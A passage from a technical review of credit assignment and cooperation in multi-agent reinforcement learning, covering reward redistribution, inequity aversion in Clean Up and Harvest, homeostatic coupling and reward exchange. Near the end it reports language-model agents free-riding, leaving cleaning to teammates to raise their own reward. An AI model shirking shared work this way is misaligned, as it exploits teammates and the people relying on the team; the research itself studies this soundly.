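This can mislead an agent. Suppose the giver in the key task could also open the second door itself. If it leaves the key for the recipient, the team receives a reward of 1, and the model assigns 30% of this to the giver. If it opens the door itself, the team takes longer and receives only 0.9, but the model assigns the giver 60%. The giver then receives 0.3 for leaving the key and 0.54 for opening the door, so it learns the worse policy. The proof adds these amounts to the original team reward instead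 of replacing it, but that doesn't change the result, because the totals are 1.3 for leaving the key and 1.44 for opening the door.

The shares add up to the team reward in both cases, so normalization doesn't prevent the problem. It guarantees only the total, but each agent learns from its own share. The October version's stronger claim would also require that no agent can raise its own reward at the team's expense, which equal totals don't ensure.

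The same example contradicts another claim in the February version, that redistribution changes the size of an agent's policy gradient but not its direction. The proof multiplies the team reward by the agent's share and then treats the share as a constant. In the example, the share is 0.3 after one choice and 0.6 after the other, which is enough to reverse the gradient. The rewritten paper's abstract no longer includes this claim.

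Dividing the reward only over time steps is safer than also dividing it among agents. If all agents receive the same reward at each step and these rewards add up to the team reward, each agent's undiscounted total stays the same, and so does the best joint policy. Xiao and colleagues prove this for AREL on the condition that its predicted rewards add up exactly to the team reward. Normalizing the predictions would ensure that they do.

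Even then, rewards that depend on the final outcome can give a policy gradient the wrong signal. Suppose the model puts the whole reward of a successful episode on step 1, before the giver drops the key. The total is correct, but no reward follows the drop, so the giver doesn't learn to repeat it. AREL avoids this error by computing each step's reward only from what has happened up to that step. But whether the recipient will use the key isn't yet known when the giver drops it, so AREL has to give the drop an average reward over the possible outcomes.

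### Results in battles and football

The experiments are more favourable to TAR² than its proofs are. Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² in three battles in SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft tasks, and three scenarios in Google Research Football. They added up the points each team earned during an episode and gave the total as a reward at the end. All methods used MAPPO as the learning algorithm, so they differed only in how they divided the reward.

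| Method | Division of the team reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | Same amount for every step and agent | Stopped improving early |
| AREL | Over time steps | Generally below STAS, with sudden collapses in football |
| AREL, modified | Over time steps and agents | Generally below STAS, with sudden collapses in football |
| STAS | Over time steps and agents, with Shapley estimates | Generally second best |
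| TAR² | Over time steps and agents, with the final outcome and normalization | Highest return in all six tasks |

Kapoor and colleagues report median episode returns throughout training instead of win rates, because returns also reflect partial success. They suggest that AREL and STAS were less stable because nothing limits the size of the rewards these models predict.

In football, TAR² also matched or exceeded the best agents that received rewards directly from the environment, even though its own agents had only a single team total to learn from. Some of the agents in the comparison received the team's points at every step, and others received points for their own contributions, either at every step or at the end. This is a strong result because rewards at every step were meant to show roughly the best performance that redistribution could achieve.

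Removing the final outcome from the model lowered performance considerably and made it fluctuate more. Removing normalization made training unstable, and the agents settled on worse policies. Removing the action-prediction task slowed learning and made results vary more. The final outcome was therefore useful in these games, despite the problems it creates in theory. This may be because a football or battle score builds up from many events, so the last step reveals less of the total than an open door does.

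None of these experiments tests giving. In the battles, all agents gain from attacking the same enemies, and no agent has to part with a tool that only a teammate can use. A football pass comes closer, since one player gives up the ball so that another can score. But the published returns measure only how well the teams did, not whether the pass received any credit or whether a player passed when keeping the ball would have brought it more reward. Kapoor and colleagues leave a detailed study of the individual rewards to future work. Xiao and colleagues did examine one episode of a task that requires coordination but no giving, in which three agents had to cover three landmarks. They found that AREL predicted higher rewards when agents near the same landmark moved apart.

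The Manitokan task would be a more direct test. MAPPO agents there learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key, so adding TAR² to the same agents would show whether they can learn to drop it when the reward is redistributed. The individual rewards for each door would have to be handled separately, because TAR² would otherwise divide them between the two agents.

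## Clean Up and Harvest: immediate penalties in place of late consequences

An agent in the Manitokan task gives up no reward by dropping the key after using it. In *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied groups of five agents in two grid games where agents do give up reward to help. In Clean Up, someone has to stop collecting apples to clean a river, and in Harvest, everyone has to leave some apples uneaten. Hughes and colleagues gave agents an immediate penalty for earning more or less than the others, so that they could learn to cooperate without first learning the late consequences of selfishness.

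### A dirty river and a shrinking orchard

In Clean Up, an agent earns 1 point for every apple it eats. The apples grow in a field watered by a river elsewhere on the map. At each time step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn nothing for it and miss apples while away from the field. Every agent can eat the apples that grow because of the cleaning.

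Apples are also worth 1 point in Harvest, but they grow back faster when more remain nearby. An empty square with at least three apples within two steps refills with probability 0.05 per time step, or after 20 time steps on average. The average rises to 50 time steps with two apples nearby and 200 with one. With none nearby, the square stays empty for the rest of the episode. An agent that eats the last apples in a patch gets its points immediately, but the whole group loses every apple that would have grown there later.

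In both games, each agent sees a 15×15-square window and can fine the others with a second beam. When a fine succeeds, the agent that fires loses 1 point and the agent it hits loses 50.

Hughes and colleagues call these games *intertemporal social dilemmas* because, over the next few steps, an agent earns most by not cooperating, whatever the others do. They check for the dilemma with a *Schelling diagram*, which plots one line for the return of an agent that cooperates and another for the return of one that doesn't, both against the number of other agents that cooperate.

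The table gives an invented example based on Clean Up. Each cleaner makes enough apples grow for all five agents to eat 4 each, but an agent that cleans has time to eat only half of its share.

| Other agents that clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return if the agent cleans | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Return if it doesn't clean | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Each agent earns 10 points if everyone cleans and 0 if nobody does. But once two others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying in the field. The group therefore tends to end up with one or two cleaners and a total of 18 or 32 points, instead of the 50 it would earn if everyone cleaned. A group with no cleaners has a different problem. The first agent to clean would gain 2 points, so if no agent learns to clean, the cause is a failure of learning and not a missing incentive.

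The real games are too complex to work out such returns by hand, so Hughes and colleagues trained agents in modified versions. In Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few remained. The resulting diagrams showed a social dilemma in both games.

### Envy, guilt and smoothed rewards

The penalty comes from a model of human behaviour that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In a group of N agents, agent i's reward rᵢ becomes

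uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The first penalty is for earning less than others and the second for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt, though in the program they are only numbers. The best weights they found were 5 for α and 0.05 for β.

This formula compares rewards received at the same moment, which makes little sense in a game where agents eat their apples at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare *smoothed rewards*, running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

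smoothed reward now = k × smoothed reward one step ago + reward now,

with k slightly below 1. Each agent can observe the smoothed rewards of all the others.

Suppose k is 0.9. Agent A has just eaten an apple, which raises its smoothed reward to 4.6. Agents B and C, who are also in the field, have 3.6 and 2.6. Agents D and E, who have been cleaning, have 0.6 each. A is ahead of the others by 1, 2, 4 and 4, or 2.75 on average. Its guilt penalty is 0.05 × 2.75, or about 0.14, so A receives a reward of 0.86 for the apple instead of 1.

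The penalty also continues while the apple remains in A's smoothed reward. As long as A stays ahead of everyone, that apple lowers A's reward by 0.05 now, 0.045 at the next step and so on, for a total of 0.5. If k were 0.95, the total would be 1, and an agent that was ahead would gain nothing by eating.

Envy is much stronger at these weights. D is behind the others by 4, 3, 2 and 0, so with α = 5 it loses 11.25 points at this step. If D fines A, it loses 1 point, but A is no longer ahead of it. If nobody earns anything else in the meantime, this reduces D's envy penalty by 0.75 at the next step and 0.68 at the one after, which together exceed the point it lost. An envious agent thus has a reason to punish others even if they never change their behaviour.

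### How a prompt penalty can help learning

Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system". Without it, an agent that strips a patch in Harvest has to connect that action with a shortage of apples hundreds of steps later. An agent with the guilt term receives a penalty as soon as it gets ahead. Envy works indirectly by giving other agents a reason to fine the one that is ahead. That agent then loses 50 points soon after taking the apples, instead of a few points much later.

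The penalty doesn't remove every delay. In Clean Up, cleaning can reduce a guilty agent's penalty only once apples have grown and other agents have eaten them. The agent could reduce it sooner by eating less, but that helps nobody if the river stays dirty.

A free rider's guilt also depends on how many others already cooperate. Suppose that over a short period each free rider earns 1 point more than each cooperator. If 60% of a large group cooperates, a free rider is 0.6 points ahead of the average. With a total guilt weight of 2, guilt subtracts 1.2 points, which is more than the 1-point advantage, so the free rider would have done better to cooperate. If only 40% cooperate, guilt subtracts 0.8 points and free-riding is still the better choice. Hughes and colleagues argue that early training produces several cooperators in Clean Up but not in Harvest, and they expect guilt to work only in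 Clean Up.

The experimental results mostly matched expectations. In Clean Up, five agents with the guilt term earned a higher collective return than ordinary policy gradient agents, and two of the five consistently removed large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help, probably because a fine makes staying in the field less attractive without making cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement and envy a much larger one. A single envious agent among five was enough, since the others learned from its fines to leave apples uneaten.

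Guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it, because other agents could easily exploit the guilty ones. Envy worked even when only a few agents had it, but it wasted a lot of reward, since each fine takes 51 points from the group, the equivalent of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient".

They also tested whether the timing of the penalty mattered by delivering it late. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Clean Up, and delayed envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. The agents still received penalties for inequality, so the result suggests that immediate penalties had worked by making the consequences of an action easier to learn.

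But a delay also weakens the incentive. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty that arrives 100 steps late has only 37% of the value of an immediate one. Multiplying the late penalty by 2.7 would make up for this discounting. If agents still didn't cooperate, the delay would have to be interfering with learning in some other way.

Another experiment tested something closer to giving. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one had all the apples. It could press a button to send all its uneaten apples to the other room. Ordinary agents had no reason to press the button and didn't. The guilt term gave agents a reason, and they pressed the button significantly more often, although doing so could only reduce their own apples. In a related game, envy led agents to press a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, even though they gained nothing by it.

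### When a partner's need becomes the giver's own

Another way to supply the incentive is to make the giver's own state depend on its partner's. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep an internal energy level near a target, much as an animal regulates its body. The *drive* measures how far the agent is from the target, and the agent earns reward by reducing it. Under *homeostatic coupling*, the partner's drive counts as well:

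total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

In the simplest task, one agent has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that can't get food on its own. Energy is either high or low. It falls from high to low with probability 0.1 per step, and food restores it. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low.

Suppose the giver's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the giver passes the food instead of eating it, there is a 10% chance that its own drive rises by 2.94, an average increase of 0.29. Without coupling, the giver gains nothing from passing, so eating is always better. With coupling, the partner's recovery lowers the giver's total drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, so passing is clearly better.

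Yoshida and Man compared agents that could see their partner's energy, agents with coupling, agents with both and agents with neither. Only agents with coupling learned to share, and those that could also see their partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it. Seeing the partner's energy without coupling made no difference, because it doesn't change the giver's reward.

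The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the giver had to fetch the food and carry it to a trapped partner. In one version, the giver saw only an outward expression of the partner's energy and learned to infer the energy level by training a network on its own expressions and energy levels. Pairs survived for 2,147 steps on average with coupling alone, 2,625 when the giver also observed the expression, and 2,812 when it observed the inferred energy instead. With observation alone, they survived for about 350. Coupled pairs survived for more than 1,100 steps even when the network was untrained, for reasons that remain unclear.

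In a third task, both agents could move and feed each other. An agent that had an accident couldn't move until its partner fed it, so keeping the partner healthy could benefit the agent itself later. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, help received that much later adds almost nothing to an agent's expected return. Agents without coupling didn't learn to help here either. With coupling, an agent was rewarded as soon as its partner ate.

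This also limits what the experiments can show about learning to give a tool. Food helps the partner immediately, and in the first two tasks the partner doesn't need to learn anything. If the recipient first had to learn how to use the gift, the giver's reward would again be delayed, because coupling would reward the giver only when the recipient's condition improved.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) separates the incentive from learning by using an agent that plans ahead with fixed rules. In a one-step game, the agent has an energy of 0.55 and its partner 0.20. The agent eats its food unless the coupling weight is above about 0.91, in which case it passes the food to its partner. In a corridor task, a coupled agent fetched food and delivered it at step 9, which reduced its own final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised its partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. The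 helping stopped when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a false signal of the partner's energy.

This agent's rules gave observed energy no influence on its choices, so observation alone could not have produced helping. Even with coupling, the agent didn't help at any weight up to 1 when moving and staying alive used more energy.

### Doing without the others' rewards

Inequity aversion requires each agent to know the others' rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but not among cars from competing manufacturers. It also changes the agent's objective, so an agent may learn behavior that scores well on the new objective but badly on the original one. Reward exchange and direct reward transfers between agents change incentives too, but inequity aversion can also make agents destroy reward without anyone else receiving it.

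*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) addresses the first objection. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to the other agents' observations and actions, and uses the estimates in place of their true rewards. If another agent eats an apple, for instance, the model predicts 1 point, because the agent itself would earn that. The agent still needs the others' observations and actions during training, but afterwards it acts on its own observations alone.

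Another weakness of smoothed rewards is that they count only past rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river appears badly off, although apples will soon grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead, in which the agent uses its own critic to estimate how much reward it would get from the other agent's position. Suppose an agent in the field is 3 points ahead of a cleaner. If its critic estimates that the cleaner's position will bring 2 points more than its own, the gap shrinks to 1 point, which reduces the pressure on the field agent to stop eating.

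In Clean Up with five agents and a full view of the map, inequity-averse agents with the estimates and the look-ahead produced more apples than those with true rewards, and the poorest agent's return more than doubled. The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, so this doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards. They also stopped eating when Mohamed and colleagues set a strong guilt penalty, so only a weak one was usable.

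Agents that received a bonus for the others' true rewards produced the most apples, about 1,530 per episode. However, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimates produced about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples.

Their success depended on the full view. When each agent saw only a 15×15 window, as in the original experiments, the look-ahead got the other agents' positions wrong and cooperation collapsed. Removing the look-ahead only partly restored cooperation.

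A second method from the same paper was more robust. It leaves the reward unchanged and alters the policy gradient's multiplier instead:

own advantage + weight × average score of the other agents.

The score measures how much better or worse things went for another agent than the first agent's critic predicted. If an agent strips a patch in Harvest, the critic immediately lowers its estimate of the reward the others can still collect there. Their scores turn negative, and the action loses credit long before the missing apples reduce anyone's reward. This early signal is based on the action's predicted consequences, whereas the signal from inequity aversion depends on which agents are ahead.

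With this method, agents in a seven-agent version of Harvest earned twice as much as PPO agents and on average ate their apples four times as late. They also kept cooperating when they had the smaller view. Agents given a bonus for the others' true rewards produced more than these agents, but almost all of the extra apples went to one agent. The method weakens in larger groups because it averages the scores over all the other agents.

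The same experiments cast doubt on the earlier success of envy in Harvest. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards had a collective return of −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. At 51 points per fine, a loss of that size takes at least 38 fines per episode. These experiments used a different learning algorithm and more agents than Hughes and colleagues' five, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the new result suggests that punishment by envious agents can easily become excessive.

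### Choosing how strong a preference should be

Researchers usually choose the strength of a social preference by trial and error. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations*, instead let biases towards cooperation develop through simulated natural selection. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, took the strength of a guilt penalty from human data.

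The data came from a brain-imaging study in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner. Mehta and Shah didn't use the brain scans. From the participants' reported happiness, they estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves. The estimate was 1.118, and they used this number as the weight of the penalty for two agents playing a similar game:

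penalty = weight × the amount by which the partner's result falls short of the lottery's average.

Suppose the safe payment is 10 and the lottery pays 22 or 4 with equal probability, 13 on average. If the partner gets 4, the shortfall is 9. With a weight of 1.118, the expected penalty is about 5, so the lottery is worth about 8 to the agent that chooses, and the safe payment is better. With a weight of 0.5, the lottery is worth 10.75 and remains the better choice.

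With the calibrated weight of 1.118, the agents chose the safe payment 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. The rate was 39.8% with a weight of 1, 15% with 0.5 and 10.1% without a penalty. But the calibrated weight has a standard error of 7.39, so the human data are also compatible with a weight of zero or 10. The estimate is in points of happiness per bad result, and Mehta and Shah give no reason why it should work as a penalty per unit of money. They trained the agents only once for each weight, so the small difference between the rates at 1 and 1.118 could be chance. The partner's result comes immediately after the choice, so, as they point out, the task doesn't test delayed credit assignment.

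Another proposal changes the form of the preference. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for the other agent's return with a preference for equal returns. For two agents with positive returns, the combined value is

[a × (own return)^ρ + (1 − a) × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight a sets how much the agent's own return counts, and a smaller ρ favours equality more. With a and ρ both at 0.5, returns of 9 and 1 have a combined value of 4, while returns of 5 and 5 have a value of 5. With ρ = 1, both pairs would have a value of 5. The formula uses returns from the current step onward, so an agent isn't penalised for what it earned earlier. But the formula requires the other agent's rewards, and it loses the early signal because the returns include the delayed and unrelated rewards that make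 credit assignment difficult.

Wei and colleagues tested this in a two-agent version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table shows the average collective reward per 1,000-step episode and the number of runs in which both agents cleaned regularly.

| What the agents learned from | Collective reward | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 310 | 9 of 10 |
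| Team reward | 180 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 120 | 0 of 10 |

The combined preference also did best in two-agent Harvest, with 720 points against 430 for inequity aversion, though that comparison used a single random starting point.

The team-reward result helps separate the two causes of failure, because these agents had an incentive to find a better arrangement and still didn't learn it. They shared every apple's reward equally, so each would have received more if they had split the cleaning and earned 310 points instead of 180. Instead, one agent did all the cleaning and the other collected the apples.

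## Sharing a fixed part of each agent's reward: how much is enough

In the two-agent version of Clean Up, agents that shared every apple equally still left all the cleaning to one of them. Under reward exchange, agents share only a part of their reward: each of n agents keeps a fixed part s and divides the rest equally among the others. The agents commit to s before the game starts, so nobody has to decide during play which acts deserve a payment. Each agent then receives

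s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the other agents' rewards.

Each agent keeps everything it earns when s = 1, and the agents split every reward equally when s = 1/n, which is a full team reward. If seven agents use s = 0.25, an agent that eats an apple worth 1 point keeps 0.25 and each of the other six receives 0.125, so the total is still 1 point.

### When a gift pays under sharing

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the *self-interest level* s\* as the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep, sharing the rest, while each still prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. If s\* is high, a little sharing is enough. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and brings its partner 3. When both agents keep three quarters of their rewards and give each other the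 rest, cooperating loses an agent 0.75 points and brings it 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from its partner, so it is indifferent. If they keep any less, cooperating is better, so s\* is 0.75.

The same calculation works for a gift that costs the giver c and is worth b to one recipient. The giver would have kept only a part s of c, and it receives its share of b. Giving pays when

(1 − s)/(n − 1) × b > s × c, or b/c > s(n − 1)/(1 − s).

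For seven agents with s = 0.29, the threshold is 0.29 × 6 / 0.71, or about 2.45. An agent that gives up 1 point to help another therefore gains after sharing only if the recipient gets more than 2.45 points. Under a full team reward the threshold is 1, so the giver gains from every gift that raises the group's total.

This threshold also rises when the benefit is delayed or the recipient is unskilled. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a benefit that arrives 50 steps after the gift, b/c must exceed about 4.05. If the recipient is also untrained and uses the gift only one time in twenty, b/c must exceed 81. A level of sharing that makes giving worthwhile between trained agents can therefore be too low while the recipient is still learning.

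Larger groups also need more sharing, because the recipient divides what it shares among all the other agents, and most of it goes to agents that did not help it. Solving the inequality for s, the fraction of its reward each agent keeps, gives an upper limit of b / (b + c(n − 1)). If a gift lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, agents can keep up to 75% of their rewards in a group of two, 33% in a group of seven, and only 3% in a group of a hundred.

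Willis and colleagues show that agents can avoid this dilution if each shares its reward only with the agent that helps it. In a ring where every agent can help one neighbour, agents can keep 75% of their reward however large the ring is. Choosing who receives a share brings no advantage when each agent's help benefits all the others equally. It also requires the agents to know in advance who will help whom, which is impossible in the Manitokan task because either agent may find the key first.

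Hamilton's rule in biology gives a similar threshold. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave agents artificial genes and added the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, weighted by genetic similarity h. An agent then gains by helping when hb > c. Under reward exchange, (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)) replaces h. It is about 0.41 for seven agents with s = 0.29.

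In one of their experiments, 64 agents with different genes played prisoner's dilemmas against each other. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b, as the rule predicts, and without the added rewards they all defected. Each choice had its full effect immediately, so the experiment shows only that agents can find such a threshold when there is no delay.

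### Estimating the level by training

Willis and the same three colleagues later extended the idea to games too complex for a payoff table. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates s\* by training PPO agents, each with its own network, in seven-agent versions of Harvest (called Commons Harvest) and Clean Up.

Training starts with a single agent that keeps all its reward. The researchers add players one at a time until there are seven, then lower s in nine steps, from about 0.77 to 0.14. They chose these steps by the ratio of the weight on an agent's own reward to the weight on another agent's, which falls from 20:1 to 1:1. This ratio equals the gift threshold, so at 5:2, where s is about 0.29, a gift must be worth 2.5 times what the giver loses. Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and the whole sequence was repeated from five random starting points.

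The gradual start is meant to let agents learn how the game works before they have to deal with others. It also tends to produce selfish agents, which makes the test demanding. If these agents change their behaviour once s is low enough, selfishness is probably not a stable outcome at that level of sharing.

To estimate s\*, the researchers first found the s with the highest average total reward. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to check which other values of s had significantly lower averages, with a cut-off of p = 0.1. Their estimate is the largest s whose average was not significantly lower. The table shows average total rewards near the threshold, with standard deviations in brackets.

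| Part kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

The estimates are between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The threshold in Commons Harvest is sharp, since the total almost doubles in one step and varies much less afterwards. The Clean Up estimate depends on the p-value cut-off. The p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have raised the estimate to the same range as in Commons Harvest.

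In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples in all five runs. Groups of five or more ate everything early in the episode, and nothing grew back. Sharing reward ended this, but the seven agents together still collected less than one agent had collected alone. At s = 0.14 they had a full team reward, so each would have earned more if one had harvested as the single agent did while the other six stood in an empty corner. They didn't learn this arrangement or a better one, despite the incentive.

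In Clean Up, a recording of one run shows how sharing rewards changed the agents' roles. Before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the river was so dirty that apples had stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It picked no apples but received part of the reward for every apple the others picked.

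This need not leave the cleaner much worse off than the others. If s is 0.25 and the other six agents pick 4,613 apples in equal numbers, the cleaner receives about 577 points and each of the others about 673. Without sharing, the cleaner would receive nothing.

The researchers also trained new sets of seven agents without the gradual steps, starting from agents that had only ever played alone. Agents that kept all their reward failed to cooperate. Agents at s\* and agents with a full team reward both learned to cooperate, and those at s\* did best in both games. Agents that kept slightly more than s\* also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. These agents had no selfish habits to give up, so s\* is better understood as the level at which cooperation can replace established selfishness than as a strict limit on learning to cooperate.

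The researchers suggest that agents did better at s\* because agents that keep more of their own reward can more easily tell which of their actions worked and are less likely to become lazy, but they didn't measure either effect. The gradual runs also give only weak evidence that too much sharing does harm, because the averages just below s\* in the table were not significantly lower than the best. The Manitokan results are consistent with the explanation, though, since agents there did worse with the collective reward alone than with both collective and individual rewards.

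### Externality Mushrooms: when helping already pays

The study's third game looks like a social dilemma, but helping turns out to be in each agent's own interest. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents gather mushrooms of four colours:

- A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it.
- A green mushroom gives 2 points, divided equally among all five agents.
- A blue mushroom gives 3 points, divided among the four agents that didn't eat it.
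- An orange mushroom destroys red ones, so agents can use it as a punishment.

Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one receives 0.4 points instead of 1, which is 0.6 less. But it receives another 0.4 each time any agent eats one of the additional green mushrooms. Assuming a discount factor of 0.99, two additional green mushrooms make up for the loss if agents eat them within 28 steps, ignoring the red mushrooms that would have grown instead.

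PPO agents that trained with five players from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, although each would have earned more by switching to a cooperative policy. The researchers attribute this failure to temporal credit assignment, because the benefit of eating a green mushroom comes many steps later, when other agents eat the mushrooms that grow from it.

Agents did learn to eat green mushrooms when the number of players grew gradually during training. A red mushroom gives its eater 1 point. A green one gives a single player the full 2 points, but its eater receives only 1 point with two players and 0.67 with three. By the time a green mushroom brings less immediate reward than a red one, the agents are already in the habit of eating green ones and benefit when others eat them too.

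This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers didn't test it directly, for example by making the mushrooms grow back faster. Adding players gradually also changes more than the immediate reward, since it gives agents extra training and lets them learn the game before their partners' behaviour complicates it.

The total reward fell slightly as the agents shared more of their own rewards. The researchers then mixed agents that had learned to eat green mushrooms with agents that preferred red ones, and found that the total was highest when one of the five agents preferred red. Their definition of a social dilemma requires every additional cooperator to raise the total, so this game does not qualify.

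However, sharing was tested only on agents that had already learned to eat green mushrooms, and it might have helped those that had not. When s is below 0.4, an agent that eats a red mushroom keeps less than 0.4 points. Eating a green one still brings it 0.4, because every agent receives the same amount and sharing equal rewards leaves them unchanged. Eating green would then bring more immediate reward than eating red, and the agent would no longer have to learn about the delayed benefit.

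A related experiment supports this possibility. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built faster versions of several such games and trained PPO agents at different levels of sharing. In their five-agent mushroom game, the average return rose from 232 without sharing to 415 when agents kept a third of their reward, and was 398 with a full team reward. The rules differ somewhat; for instance, orange mushrooms take 0.2 points from every agent, and agents can't move while they digest. The two results are compatible if sharing helps agents that haven't yet learned to cooperate but adds little for those that have.

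### Lazy agents and noisy rewards

Under a shared reward, an agent can become lazy and contribute little, like the weaker football player in Sunehag and colleagues' example. Unlike ordinary free-riding, laziness under a full team reward leaves the agent worse off. If seven agents split the reward equally, an agent that could add 70 apples to the total gives up 10 points by doing nothing, so its laziness is a failure of learning.

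An invented example shows how sharing affects what agents can learn. Each of seven agents has a reward that varies randomly between episodes, with a standard deviation of 5. One agent can learn a skill, such as using a tool, that adds 1 point to its own reward. Another can learn to make a gift that lowers its own reward by 1 point and raises a skilled recipient's by 4. The table shows how many episodes an agent needs with the action, and how many without it, before the action's effect on its own reward equals two standard errors.

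| Part kept, s | Learning the skill | Learning to give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Giving doesn't pay |
| 0.29 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.14 (team reward) | 1,400 | 156 |

Sharing more of each agent's reward strengthens the giver's incentive to help and, if the recipient is already skilled, makes the benefit of the gift easier to detect. But it also makes the recipient's skill harder to learn, because the recipient keeps less of the reward it earns and receives more reward unrelated to its actions. Giving brings the giver no reward until the recipient has that skill, so full sharing can delay the evidence that giving works, even though it provides the strongest incentive to give.

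The giver's reward also becomes noisier than necessary because it includes a share of six other agents' rewards, and the gift affects only one of them. If the giver and the recipient split their rewards equally and only with each other, the giver would need 44 episodes of each kind instead of 156.

Radke, Larson and colleagues prove in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) that sharing rewards across a team can both help and hinder learning. In their simplest example, visiting one place earns nothing but unlocks a reward at another. An agent may receive a share of a reward just as it visits the first place, because a teammate happens to be collecting at the second. This is more likely with more teammates, so sharing can shorten the delay between the visit and a reward. But an agent that does nothing receives the same share. As the team grows, the average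 reward becomes nearly constant whatever any one agent does, and agents can no longer learn from it.

In a slightly larger version with two useless places, a single agent earned 25% of the highest possible reward and a pair earned 67%. In bigger teams, the agents came to expect almost the same reward from every action. In Clean Up, the average reward per agent was highest in teams of two or four, where half the agents cleaned. In teams of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to clean the same part of the river.

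These experiments changed both team size and the number of agents on the map, so crowding may explain some of the decline. Crowding is less likely to explain the results of *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), which varied how much agents valued their own reward, their team's and the whole population's. With some mixtures, agents earned over 30% more than when they were rewarded only with the whole population's average.

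Language-model agents have similar problems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) had models play repeated trials of a Clean Up variant and keep notes. After a successful trial, some wrote that they would rely on others to clean, and they may have credited the high reward mainly to harvesting. Four models, including GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cleaned less and received less reward in later trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning. A model could also clean less because leaving the work to others can raise its own reward, so the notes are important evidence that some models misjudged what had caused their success.

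A team reward doesn't remove the problem for language models either. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in both older systems and teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding as an open problem, since under a shared reward an agent that says almost nothing receives as much credit as the others.

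### Individual, exchanged and common rewards compared

Guo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of sharing levels, testing five levels in each of nine games. They describe each level by the ratio of the weight on another agent's reward to the weight on the agent's own, from 0 with individual rewards to 1 with a common reward. The gift threshold is 1 divided by this ratio, so at 0.25 a gift must be worth four times what the giver gives up, and at 0.5 twice as much. The table shows average returns in three of the games.

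| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

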